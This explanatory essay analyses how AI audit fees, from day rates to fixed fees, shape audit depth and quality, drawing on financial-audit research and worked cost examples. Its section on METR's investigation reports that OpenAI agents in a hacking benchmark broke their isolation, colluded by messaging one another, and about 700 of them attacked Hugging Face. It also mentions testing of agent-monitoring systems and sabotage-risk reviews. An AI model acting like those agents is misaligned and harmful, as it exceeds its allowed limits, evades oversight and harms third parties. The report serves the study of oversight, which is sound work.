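# How the pricing of AI audits affects their depth and quality

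## What an AI audit is and how auditors charge for it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by an outside party. The auditor checks the system or company against stated criteria and issues a report or a certificate. Companies buy audits to reassure customers, insurers and regulators, and sometimes to find their own faults early. The fee matters because it limits how many days the auditor can afford to work, and because it often comes from the company being audited.

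Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California will bar unregistered auditors from audits under state law from 2029 (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). Six developers have also voluntarily pledged to the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

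### What people buy under the name

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) criticizes policy people for using auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Practitioners also disagree about the terms. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an accounting-software company, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that she avoids "AI audit" because people confuse it with a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. She is also wary of "assurance", a term some jurisdictions regulate. These terms cover four quite different kinds of purchase.

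The first is a bias audit, which tests whether a tool treats groups of people differently. Robert Seamans of New York University gave the Journal of Accountancy the example of a large company that wants to know that its résumé-screening software does not systematically favour or reject people from certain protected groups. The auditor compares the rates at which applicants from each group pass. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass, the auditor reports that the women's rate is three quarters of the men's. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* discusses a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring tools.

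Certification of an AI management system mostly assesses the company rather than its software, usually against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern their AI. If a bank uses a model to help decide on loans, the certifier checks that the bank has policies for the model, has made someone responsible for it, assesses its risks and acts on what it learns, but the certificate does not measure how often the model gets a loan wrong.

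A security-style attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's controls, which are its checks and safeguards. Accountants in the United States already write these opinions about firms that handle other companies' data, in a family of reports called System and Organization Controls (SOC). A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The seller of an AI customer-service agent might commission a similar report so that each new buyer doesn't have to inspect the product. EY, one of the largest accounting firms, has been updating its SOC reports with AI systems in mind.

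Evaluations of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) look least like ordinary auditing. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's safety claims, whether or not it issues a formal opinion. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a pilot report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR looked at Anthropic's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts this review among the first to reach even the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance.

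The sellers also differ in scale. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, cites a UK government estimate that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the country, 84 of them specialists, with combined revenues of just over £1 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people worldwide work on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI.

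### Scope, depth and quality

The scope of an audit is the set of systems, risks, periods and questions it must cover under the contract. Its depth is the amount of testing and evidence behind each conclusion, which one can measure in days, computing, access and checks made. An auditor could spend sixty days on one chatbot or two days on each of thirty systems, and the bill would be the same if the day rate were the same.

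A deep audit with a narrow scope can still mislead. A developer runs internal research models, partner previews and customer-specific versions alongside its flagship product, so an auditor can be right about the flagship without having examined a riskier system. The period an audit covers matters too, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

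The lowest of their four levels typically takes a few weeks and gives auditors access to several versions of a model through the developer's programming interface, along with a little private information. The second takes months at least and adds internal documents and interviews with staff. The third takes years and lets auditors study the model's internals and pursue any area of concern. The fourth is continuous verification designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditor. When the paper appeared in January 2026, only the lowest level was achievable, and the top two were not yet technically feasible. Higher levels cost more, but they also widen the scope from one system towards the whole company, so the price of a level reflects both depth and scope.

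Audit quality is the chance that the auditor both finds a serious fault and reports it. This adapts a 1981 definition by the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, who described the quality of a financial audit as the market-assessed joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it (quoted in Simunic and Stein, 1986, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*). The market's estimate can be wrong, and buyers of AI audits have little to base one on, so the real chance is more useful here.

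As a formula:

quality = (chance of discovery) × (chance of reporting, once discovered)

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever a user frames the request as fiction. An auditor has an 80% chance of finding this fault and, after finding it, a 50% chance of reporting it. The quality of the audit, meaning the chance that the auditor both finds and reports the fault, is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Always finding the fault would raise quality only to 50%, while always reporting it once found would raise quality to 80%.

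Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, by DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the client's financial reporting is good. DeAngelo's is more useful for thinking about fees because it separates the chance that an auditor discovers a problem from the chance that the auditor then reports it, and money can affect both. A price that covers ten days of a twenty-day job lowers the chance of discovery. A fee that the auditor is afraid of losing lowers the chance of reporting. A larger fee may pay for more testing but also make the client too valuable to offend. If discovery rises from 80% to 90% and reporting falls from 50% to 40%, quality, which is the product of the two, drops from 40% to 36% even though the audit got deeper.

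Researchers have begun to apply similar arithmetic to AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models audits of AI agents by multiplying a catch rate by a reporting probability and a third factor for the evidence. It sets the reporting probability at 0.6, 0.9 or 1.0 as the auditor becomes more independent, and at zero when the auditor is auditing itself. These numbers are assumptions, not measured rates. The paper also points out that the developer has already missed any fault still present when the audit starts. An auditor's discovery rate therefore applies only to the faults that remain after the developer's own tests, so the 80% in the example may well be too high.

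### The ways of charging

An audit fee is a price multiplied by a quantity of work, as Simunic and Stein point out. Outsiders usually see only the total, which is a poor guide to depth because $100,000 could buy fifty days at $2,000 or a hundred days at $1,000. How the auditor charges also matters, because it determines who loses money when the work takes longer than planned.

| Way of charging | What the auditor receives | Who bears the cost of an extra day's work |
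|---|---|---|
| Day rate | A price per auditor per day, so that the bill rises with the time worked | The client |
| Fixed fee | One agreed price for a stated scope, whatever time the work takes | The auditor |
| Capped day rate | A day rate up to a maximum bill | The client up to the cap, then the auditor |
| Subscription | A regular payment for continuing checks | The auditor, until the parties renegotiate |
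| Contingent fee | A fee that depends on the result, such as a payment due only if the client gets its certificate | The auditor, who may also lose the fee |
| Payment by a third party | Money from an insurer, a regulator's fund, an industry levy or the businesses that use the system | The third party under a day rate, the auditor under a fixed fee |
| Free evaluation on donors' money | A grant or general donations, with no charge to the developer | The donors, or whichever other project gives up the day |

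If an auditor paid by the day notices something odd on the last afternoon, they can come back the next day and bill for it. An auditor on a fixed fee would work the extra day unpaid.

Real contracts mix these forms. An auditor might quote a fixed fee for the agreed scope and a day rate for anything beyond it. Auditors can also discount the first year under any of the paid forms. Setting the discounted price below cost, in the hope of profit in later years, is called low-balling. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators of frontier models rely on both philanthropy and payments from developers. They list most of the third-party options in the table as alternatives worth studying but recommend none yet, because evidence on how well these options work is limited.

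The table does not include the time that deeper audits take from the audited company's own staff, who have to find documents, set up access and sit for interviews. So even when a donor pays for the extra day, the company has some reason to want a shorter audit.

### Why financial auditing is the main comparison, and where it fails

Research on what AI audits cost and how well they work is new. Financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's accounts, has been practiced for more than a century, and Brundage and colleagues call it perhaps the richest source of analogies, both encouraging and cautionary.

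Financial auditing also has fee data. Simunic and Stein describe a 1980 study of 397 audits in the United States, of clients with assets from $500,000 to about $10 billion, and a 1984 study of 136 Australian companies. Listed companies in the United States now have to publish what they pay their auditors, which has made much larger samples possible. The American study found that the eight largest audit firms did not charge significantly higher prices than their smaller rivals, but the Australian study found that they did. Simunic and Stein attribute part of this conflict to the difficulty of separating price from quantity when only the fee is visible.

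The most important advantage is that errors in financial audits later come to light. Companies have to restate accounts that turn out to be materially wrong, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, publishes enforcement releases, and investors sue. Rajgopal and colleagues collected allegations of specific failings in specific audits by hand from those releases and lawsuits. A separate regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. Its chair called a 46% rate of deficiencies in inspections "unacceptably high", yet Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judge the accuracy of audit opinions extraordinarily high because material misstatements rarely surface. Both can be true, since a thin audit of honest accounts still reaches the correct opinion. Inspectors look at the evidence behind an opinion,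 which is close to depth, while restatements show whether the opinion was right.

The comparison is limited, probably most of all by the lack of settled criteria for AI audits. Accounting rules define a correct set of accounts, but in AI, Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI told ICAEW, part of the challenge is "What are we actually assuring for or against?" According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and is voluntary. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a columnist objected that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist.

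So the client and auditor partly work out the criteria between them, a step that Supkis Cheek calls "scope negotiation". A client who pushes the price down can therefore get an audit against easier criteria, as well as fewer days of work. Accounting standards partly prevent this in financial audits, where the criteria stay roughly the same, so studies of those audits may miss the effect. Easier criteria can lead to what *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) calls "audit washing", false assurance that lends credibility to an inadequate system.

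AI auditors also face little legal liability. An accountant who signs off on false accounts risks lawsuits and regulatory penalties, and the firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The penalties in the Illinois law that Levi and colleagues describe fall on the developer instead of the auditor. Fear of a lawsuit gives a financial auditor a reason to resist a client it wants to keep. AI auditors have less to fear and may give way more easily, so evidence from financial audits could understate how much fees affect AI auditors' reports. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured it yet.

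Finally, there is no public record of failed AI audits. Evaluators of frontier models almost always work under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often omit critical details of method. The AI Incident Database is public, but to use it to find failed audits, a researcher would need to know which of its systems had been audited and what those audits covered. A developer can also fix a model without anyone outside learning that an auditor had missed the fault. The lack of a record weakens reputation as a safeguard. DeAngelo argued that a large audit firm has good reason to stay honest because compromising its work for one client risks losing all the others, but the others leave only if they find out. Nor can researchers yet compare fees with known failures to see whether cheaper AI audits failed more often, as accounting researchers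 routinely do for financial audits.

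## What AI audits cost and what the money pays for

Published figures for AI audits run from about €3,000 for checking a single product to more than $10 million for a two-month study of frontier AI. Hardly any are prices a client paid. Auditors and clients negotiate fees in private and rarely have to disclose them, so the public figures are mostly official estimates, sellers' marketing and a few disclosures by non-profit evaluators.

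Audit prices vary mostly because the work differs. A certifier mainly pays people to read documents and interview staff. An evaluator who investigates a frontier model may spend several times as much on running AI models as on people.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Certifiers who assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001 usually charge by the day. Under their own rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the number of days depends on the client's headcount and complexity. The certifier counts the people whose work falls within the management system and starts from a baseline number of days for a company of that size. It then adds days for a complicated client, such as one that uses AI for risky decisions, and takes days off for a simple one. The fee is the result multiplied by the day rate:

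fee = (baseline days ± adjustment for complexity) × day rate

ISO/IEC 27006, an older rulebook for information-security certificates, works in a similar way. Its baseline is 5 days for a company of up to ten people, 8.5 days for 26 to 45 people, 12 days for 86 to 125 and 15 days for 276 to 425. AI certifiers may arrive at different totals, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

A software company with 100 people needs 12 days on that scale. Certifiers set their own day rates and mostly quote them privately. At an assumed rate of $2,000 a day, the first audit costs $24,000. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier comes back in each of the next two years for a visit about a third as long, or 4 days. The total over the three years is 20 days and $40,000. At $1,500 a day it would be $30,000, and at $3,000 it would be $60,000.

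These sums leave out what the company spends on preparing for the audit, which can include consultants, software and a lot of staff time. Sellers' figures for the "cost of certification" may or may not include these costs. A firm that sells preparation software also has a reason to make preparing without it look expensive.

Headcount is convenient because the certifier can check it before quoting, but it's a poor measure of how much there is to examine. A company of 40 people whose model has millions of users would start at 8.5 days, while an insurer with 400 people and one chatbot would start at 15. The adjustment for complexity can narrow that gap, but it depends on the judgment of the certifier, who is also trying to win the contract.

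If the 100-person company runs thirty AI systems, 12 days allow less than half a day for each, even before subtracting time for planning the visit and writing the report. Certifiers therefore examine a sample. This is reasonable for a certificate about how a company manages its AI, but the certificate isn't evidence that anyone tested all thirty systems.

### Product checks, bias audits and repeated testing

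When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €3,000 to €7,500. It expected the supplier to spend another €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the Act's requirements. At €2,000 a day, the verification cost would cover about one and a half to four days of an assessor's time.

The Commission's estimate seems low for a serious technical examination. The Commission made it before anyone had carried out an assessment under the Act, and had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable. The figure is also an average, and the Act lets many suppliers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so it is a poor guide to what an outside assessor would charge for a difficult case.

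Bias audits have no comparable official cost estimate. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to publish a summary of the audit results, but not what they paid. The available prices therefore come mainly from firms that sell the audits, and these firms may advertise a low starting price to attract clients.

Audit prices probably vary with how hard it is to get the records. Once the auditor has clean records of who applied, which group they belonged to and who passed, calculating the pass rates takes very little time or computing. Getting those records is slower, because an employer may have stored them in several systems or never have recorded applicants' race at all. Auditing a second tool that draws on the same records should therefore cost much less than auditing the first, while auditing the same tool at a second employer may require gathering a new set of records.

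Certificates and bias audits usually describe a system at one time or over a past period. A newer product from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC adds repeated tests. It pairs SOC 2 examinations with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, an accountant examines the controls, and testers return every quarter to run technical tests on the agents.

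Quarterly retesting can account for much of an audit's yearly cost. If, for illustration, the SOC 2 examination costs $30,000 and each round of tests costs $5,000, the year's total is $50,000, and the tests make up 40% of it. Later rounds should be cheap if the testers can rerun the same automated tests. But if the client has given its agent new tools since the last round, the testers have to design new tests, and the fourth round could cost as much as the first. A low price for retesting may therefore mean that the automation is efficient, or that the testers are running old tests on a changed product.

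Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in this market growing. She also warns that smaller firms will drop out if assurance costs too much. She wants reports to make clear what the assessors left out, which a buyer would need to know to compare two quotes.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public account of the resources a deep examination uses comes from an investigation that had no fee. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside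 researchers found when OpenAI let them investigate.

The team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The team and OpenAI planned a two-day visit to OpenAI's premises, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back twice, on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, which brought the total to six days. METR published the report on 26 August.

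Both return visits improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To check how complete the new set was, the researchers tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

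Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they read selected passages and used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, often with one agent managing many others. METR estimates that this took about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a developer's models), which OpenAI provided free. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than that to provide, since the price customers pay normally includes a profit margin.

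The spending comes to about $67,000 per day on site, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also had to raise the limit on how fast the team could use the model, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. With only two days and the original limit, the team couldn't have reached the same depth even with unlimited credits.

Even so, the investigation was narrow. It covered seven agreed questions and did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A full investigation would have cost much more.

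METR has since estimated that a rigorous two-month study would cost over $10 million. At the daily rate of the Hugging Face investigation, sixty days would use about $4 million of credits. The remaining $6 million or more would have to go to heavier computing, more people or tighter security. More people alone probably wouldn't explain it, since ten researchers at $2,000 a day each would cost under $1 million over two months.

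METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Even if METR spent all of it on such studies, it could pay for at most seven.

### Which costs grow with depth

The cost of a technical audit has four main parts, which behave differently as the audit gets deeper.

| Cost | What it pays for | What happens in a deeper audit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Planning, interviews, tests, judgment and writing | Grows with the number of questions and with how far the auditor follows each one |
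| Computing | Running the audited model, and running other models to analyse records | Grows with the volume of records and the number of experiments, sometimes very fast |
| Access and security | Safe premises, accounts, equipment and the developer's work in preparing data | Mostly a set-up cost, with a jump whenever the auditor needs more sensitive material |
| Report review | Agreeing what the auditor may publish | Has a fixed minimum, then grows with the amount of confidential evidence in the report |

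Staff time is the easiest cost to estimate. In two other projects, METR tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and a METR employee and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks on OpenAI's. At five working days a week, that is 15 days of work for the first project and 30 for the second, or $30,000 and $60,000 at $2,000 a day. Both projects found new vulnerabilities, so staff time can add a lot of depth when the task is to look for weaknesses in one system.

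Providing access to the Hugging Face records took OpenAI's time as well as the researchers'. OpenAI's staff assembled datasets on request and switched off safety filters that had been blocking the analysis, and nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the team in some depth. Once an auditor has set up secure access, using it for a second question adds little cost, so a longer audit spreads the set-up cost over more findings. A new kind of access, such as to the model's internals, may require a new set-up.

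Auditors also bear some of the security costs. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), by the research group MINT, describes Carly Tryens's argument, written for the auditing institute AVERI, that rules require audits to be secure but give little guidance on how to achieve this. She favours deep access through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets outsiders examine material without taking it away. According to MINT, AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, although it accepts API credits from several developers.

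The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens* reports that a METR researcher accidentally exposed a key to the organization's account for general-access models, and attackers used about $600,000 of its free credits. That is one and a half times what the Hugging Face investigation used. Because METR wasn't paying for the credits, it had no bill that would have revealed the theft. An evaluator that can miss $600,000 of someone else's use will also struggle to say what its own work costs, so estimates of donated computing are probably less accurate than they look.

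Report review can take a surprising amount of time. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published Hugging Face report, and it and the researchers had to agree on wording to describe what was removed. The private version contained over 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in public, so the researchers paraphrased others. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just spent months working with several parties to inform the public about AI risk, objects that evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. An auditor with more private evidence has more to justify, and if the fee doesn't cover this work, the cheapest response is to publish less.

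### Why a day rate doesn't cover computing

A day rate works fairly well for a certifier because nearly all of the cost is people. It would leave out most of the cost of the Hugging Face investigation. Three researchers spent six days on site, and at $2,000 a day, those 18 days of work come to $36,000, while the computing bill was eleven times that.

This undercounts the staff time, since the team also had to analyse and write between visits. If all three had worked full time for the four weeks between their arrival and publication, the total would be 60 days and $120,000, still less than a third of the computing bill. The researchers would have had to charge more than $6,600 a day to match that bill.

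If an auditor included computing in its day rate, it would have to charge about $24,000 a day to recover $436,000 from the 18 days on site. At that rate, one person's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring would cost over $360,000 instead of $30,000. The rate would be far too high for work that relies on people, yet still too low for an investigation with ten times as many transcripts.

The auditor also can't know the right figure when it quotes. OpenAI gave the researchers about 285 transcripts at the start and about 1,300 by the end, and the extra ones needed analysis regardless of how many days the contract allowed. An auditor that set its price after seeing only the first batch would have badly underestimated the work. If it had quoted $50,000 and agreed to pay for its own computing, it would have run out of money early in the analysis and had good reason to read fewer transcripts,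 use a cheaper model or skip repeating an analysis that looked wrong.

Using human readers instead of AI wouldn't solve this. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take someone fifty hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of only that length would take about 8,000 working days and cost about $16 million at $2,000 a day. The AI analysis was therefore cheap for the amount of material it covered.

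The AI analysis was worse than careful human reading, however. The agents missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets, and the researchers didn't notice some errors for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. Catching more of these errors would have needed more human checking as well as more computing. A price that covers only days worked leaves out most of the cost, which is computing, but the price also has to cover the people who check whether the results are true.

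## How day rates and fixed fees change the hours worked

Once an auditor and a client have agreed on a price, the auditor still has to decide when to stop looking for faults. Under a fixed fee, the auditor earns nothing extra for another day's work and so needs some other reason to continue, such as fear of what will happen if a fault comes to light later.

### The value of one more day

Dan Simunic's 1980 study of American audits started from a simple model of what an audit costs the auditor. The cost of effort is the hours worked multiplied by the cost of each hour, including a normal profit. The expected liability is the loss the auditor might have to pay if the accounts turn out to be wrong, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. When audit firms compete for clients, the fee settles at the sum:

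fee = cost of effort + expected liability

Extra work raises the auditor's costs but usually lowers its expected liability, because an auditor who looks harder is less likely to miss something. So another day is worth working as long as it reduces expected liability by more than it costs.

A made-up AI audit shows where this leads. Suppose a system contains one serious fault, and the chance that the auditor has found it after d days is:

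chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−kd)

k measures how easy the fault is to find. If k is 0.1, the auditor has about a 9.5% chance of finding it on the first day. Each later day adds a little less, because the auditor is more and more likely to have found the fault already. The total chance reaches 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty.

A day of work costs the auditor $800 in wages and overheads. Missing the fault costs the auditor L on average, through lawsuits, damage to its reputation and lost work. L would be $16,000, for example, if a missed fault had a 2% chance of coming to light and would then cost the auditor $800,000.

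Under a fixed fee, the auditor has to pay for each extra day and gets only a lower risk in return. With L at $16,000, the first day is worth about $1,520 to the auditor. The seventh is worth about $840 and the eighth about $760, which is less than the $800 it costs. The auditor stops after about seven days, with a 50% chance of having found the fault. In general, the stopping point is:

d* = (1/k) × ln(kL / 800)

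If the chance of exposure rises from 2% to 5%, L rises to $40,000. The auditor then works about 16 days and has an 80% chance of finding the fault.

The fee does not appear in this formula, so raising a fixed fee does not by itself make the audit deeper. If L is $16,000, an auditor paid $20,000 and an auditor paid $30,000 both stop after seven days, and the second keeps the extra $10,000 as profit.

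Expensive audits would still tend to be deeper in a competitive market. At an L of $16,000, seven days cost $5,600 and the remaining risk costs about $7,900, so Simunic's fee is about $13,500. At an L of $40,000, the fee is about $20,900. The more expensive audit finds more faults because the auditor has more to lose and so works longer, and the higher fee follows from that. The comparison therefore doesn't show that clients should pay more.

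If L is below $8,000, even the first day isn't worth its cost, so the auditor does only what the contract requires. L may well be that small for AI auditors, who have little to fear from lawsuits or exposure.

L also shrinks when the auditor doubts there is anything to find. If only one system in four has a serious fault and the auditor can't tell which, an L of $40,000 falls to $10,000, and the auditor stops after about two days. An auditor who trusts the developer's own tests therefore has less reason to look hard.

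### When the auditor charges by the day

Now suppose the auditor charges $1,200 a day. Each day brings in $400 more than it costs and lowers the risk of missing the fault. The auditor never wants to stop, so the audit's depth depends on how many days the client will pay for. Five days cost the client $6,000 and give a 39% chance of finding the fault, while 20 days cost $24,000 and give an 86% chance.

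Under a day rate, the client chooses how many days to buy, so the depth of the audit depends on what the client wants from it. A bank that would lose $100,000 if the audit missed the fault should pay for about 21 days, by the same arithmetic. A company that only needs a certificate to show its customers gains nothing from a deeper search, so it has a reason to buy as few days as the certifier will accept.

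Short, cheap audits may also go to the auditors who lose the least when they miss a fault. An auditor who works five days at $1,200 a day earns $2,000 after costs and has a 61% chance of missing the fault. If a miss costs the auditor $16,000, the expected loss is about $9,700, so a sensible firm turns the job down. Only an auditor who loses less than about $3,300 from a miss would take it.

| Fee | Circumstances | Days worked | Chance of finding the fault |
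|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A miss costs the auditor $16,000 | 7 | 50% |
| Fixed | A miss costs the auditor $40,000 | 16 | 80% |
| Fixed | A miss costs $40,000, but only one system in four has a fault | 2 | 20% |
| Fixed | A miss costs $16,000, and staff could earn $1,200 a day elsewhere | 3 | 25% |
| Day rate | The client pays for 5 days | 5 | 39% |
| Day rate | The client pays for 20 days | 20 | 86% |

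The fourth row shows the effect of a staff shortage. When every employee could be earning $1,200 a day on another job, an unpaid day costs the auditor $1,200 instead of $800. Few people can evaluate frontier models, so auditors may often be short of staff.

Computing costs can matter even more. If METR had worked for a fixed fee and paid for its own credits in the Hugging Face investigation, each researcher's day on site would have cost it about $23,000. Spending even one day looking for a fault as hard to find as the one in the example would then have been worthwhile only if missing it cost more than $230,000.

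Fixed fees discourage auditors from looking at all for faults that are harder to find. If a fault is five times as hard to find (k = 0.02), neither an L of $16,000 nor one of $40,000 justifies spending a day on it. Twenty paid days would give a 33% chance of finding it.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every billed day is useful, but an auditor on a day rate also earns more by working slowly. If half of the 20 days are padding, the client pays $24,000 for ten days of real work, and the chance of finding the fault is 63% instead of 86%. The client often can't tell, because it hired the auditor for expertise it doesn't have.

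Professional norms have the opposite effect. Accountants have to follow auditing standards whatever a job pays, and many would be ashamed to sign off on work they hadn't done. People who join a non-profit evaluator because they worry about AI probably care a great deal about catching dangerous faults, even if nobody would sue them for missing one, so they would work longer than an estimate of L based on money alone predicts.

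The model is least realistic when the fee is too low to cover the work. Under its formula, an auditor works seven days whether the fixed fee is $4,000 or $20,000. A real firm with a daily cost of $800 would probably budget only five days for the $4,000 audit. A low fee may therefore make an audit shallower even if a high fee doesn't make it deeper, depending on what auditors do when the budget runs out.

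The model also covers only finding faults, not reporting them.

### Evidence on hours and errors

Greece is unusual in having records of audit hours as well as fees. In *Audit effort and earnings management*, Caramanis and Lennox (2008) used the hours auditors worked on 9,738 Greek audits between 1994 and 2002.

They measured the quality of the accounts using accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. A company can inflate its profit by, for example, assuming that nearly all its customers will pay their bills. Researchers use a statistical model to predict each company's normal accruals and treat the rest as abnormal. Large positive abnormal accruals suggest that managers have pushed profits up.

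Where auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to nudge their profits up to or past zero to avoid reporting a loss. Honest error doesn't easily explain that last result, since mistakes shouldn't cluster just above zero.

Auditors don't choose their hours at random, however. They may spend longer on companies they suspect, which would hide part of the benefit of longer audits, but honest companies may also be more willing to pay for long audits, which would exaggerate it. Caramanis and Lennox controlled for this statistically, and their results held. This is fairly strong evidence for a study that wasn't an experiment, though abnormal accruals are only a sign of manipulation, and a company that is growing unusually fast can have them too.

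Several American studies, however, found that companies whose auditors put in more effort were no less likely, or even more likely, to have to correct their accounts later. Lobo and Zhao (2013), in *Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements*, attributed these results to two flaws in research design.

Longer audits can look less effective than they are because auditors work harder on risky clients. Suppose an auditor spends 20 days on each risky client and 10 on each safe one. Without an audit, 30% of the risky clients and 5% of the safe ones would publish wrong accounts. The audits cut these rates to 15% and 4%. Both groups improve, but a researcher who compares them after the audits would find wrong accounts nearly four times as often among the clients with longer audits.

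The other flaw is that researchers had mixed corrections of annual reports with corrections of quarterly reports. Auditors don't audit quarterly reports, so more work on the annual audit can't be expected to prevent errors in them. After Lobo and Zhao dealt with both flaws, they found that more audit effort was associated with fewer corrections of annual reports.

Lobo and Zhao inferred effort from audit fees, which also include expected liability and profit, so their evidence on this point is weaker than the Greek evidence. *On controlling for misstatement risk* raises another problem with this line of research. Many researchers control for risk by noting whether a company had to correct its accounts the year before, but this measure doesn't separate errors that someone had found by then from those that were still hidden. Finding an error leads the auditor to do more work and to see the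 client as riskier, and both raise the next fee. It also usually leads the company to fix the error. The higher fee then appears alongside cleaner accounts, although the discovery caused both.

*Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours* found that audit hours rose when Italy adopted international accounting standards, but the hourly rate did not. Before the change, more hours were associated with lower abnormal accruals, as in Greece. This link was weaker afterwards, possibly because auditors spent some of the extra time learning and applying the new rules, which would add hours without adding much scrutiny.

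Because the rules for AI audits are new to everyone, some of the first year's hours will go on working out what the criteria mean. The finding that more work catches more problems in financial audits probably applies to AI audits too, and METR's return visits to OpenAI are a small example. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a day of testing a model has little in common with a day of checking accounts.

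### Evidence on the form of the fee

Another Greek study, *Mandatory Corporate Governance Rules and Auditor Behavior*, tested whether higher fees buy more work by comparing audits before and after new governance rules for companies. Audit fees increased after the rules took effect, but hours did not. The study concluded that the higher fees hadn't bought better audits and might have been a premium for risk.

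This fits the claim that a higher fixed fee doesn't make an audit deeper, but it also shows a gap in the example. If auditors faced more risk, L should have risen, and they should have worked longer. They might not have if extra work couldn't reduce the new risk. Investors may sue an auditor when a client collapses, however careful the audit was. That risk raises Simunic's expected liability, and with it the fee, but gives the auditor no reason to work longer. The same study found that auditors became more independent in forming their opinions, so audit quality may have improved through reporting instead.

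The most direct test of fixed fees comes from audits of organisations that spend US federal money. In *Auditor Tenure, Fixed Fee Contracts, and the Supply of Substandard Single Audits*, Copley and Doucet (1993) studied a sample of these audits that government inspectors had already checked for quality, using the reports and the auditors' working papers. Violations of professional standards were more common under fixed-fee contracts. They were significantly less common when the contract let the client seek administrative or legal remedies for substandard work.

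The model predicts both results, since a fixed fee makes the auditor pay for extra work and a remedy clause raises L. The inspectors also read the working papers, so their judgments came close to measuring depth. The main doubt is how much of the fixed-fee result is due to the contract itself, because a town that cares mostly about price might both ask for a fixed fee and pick a weak auditor. Still, this evidence applies to AI audits better than most, because the buyers were often small organisations that needed an audit to satisfy someone else, as many buyers of AI certificates do.

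### What auditors do when the budget runs out

Audit firms turn a fee into a time budget for each part of the job. Surveys show that when the budget is too small, staff cope mainly in two ways. They may sign off on a step without finishing it, which makes the audit shallower, or do the work without recording all their time, which keeps the audit deep but hides how many hours it took.

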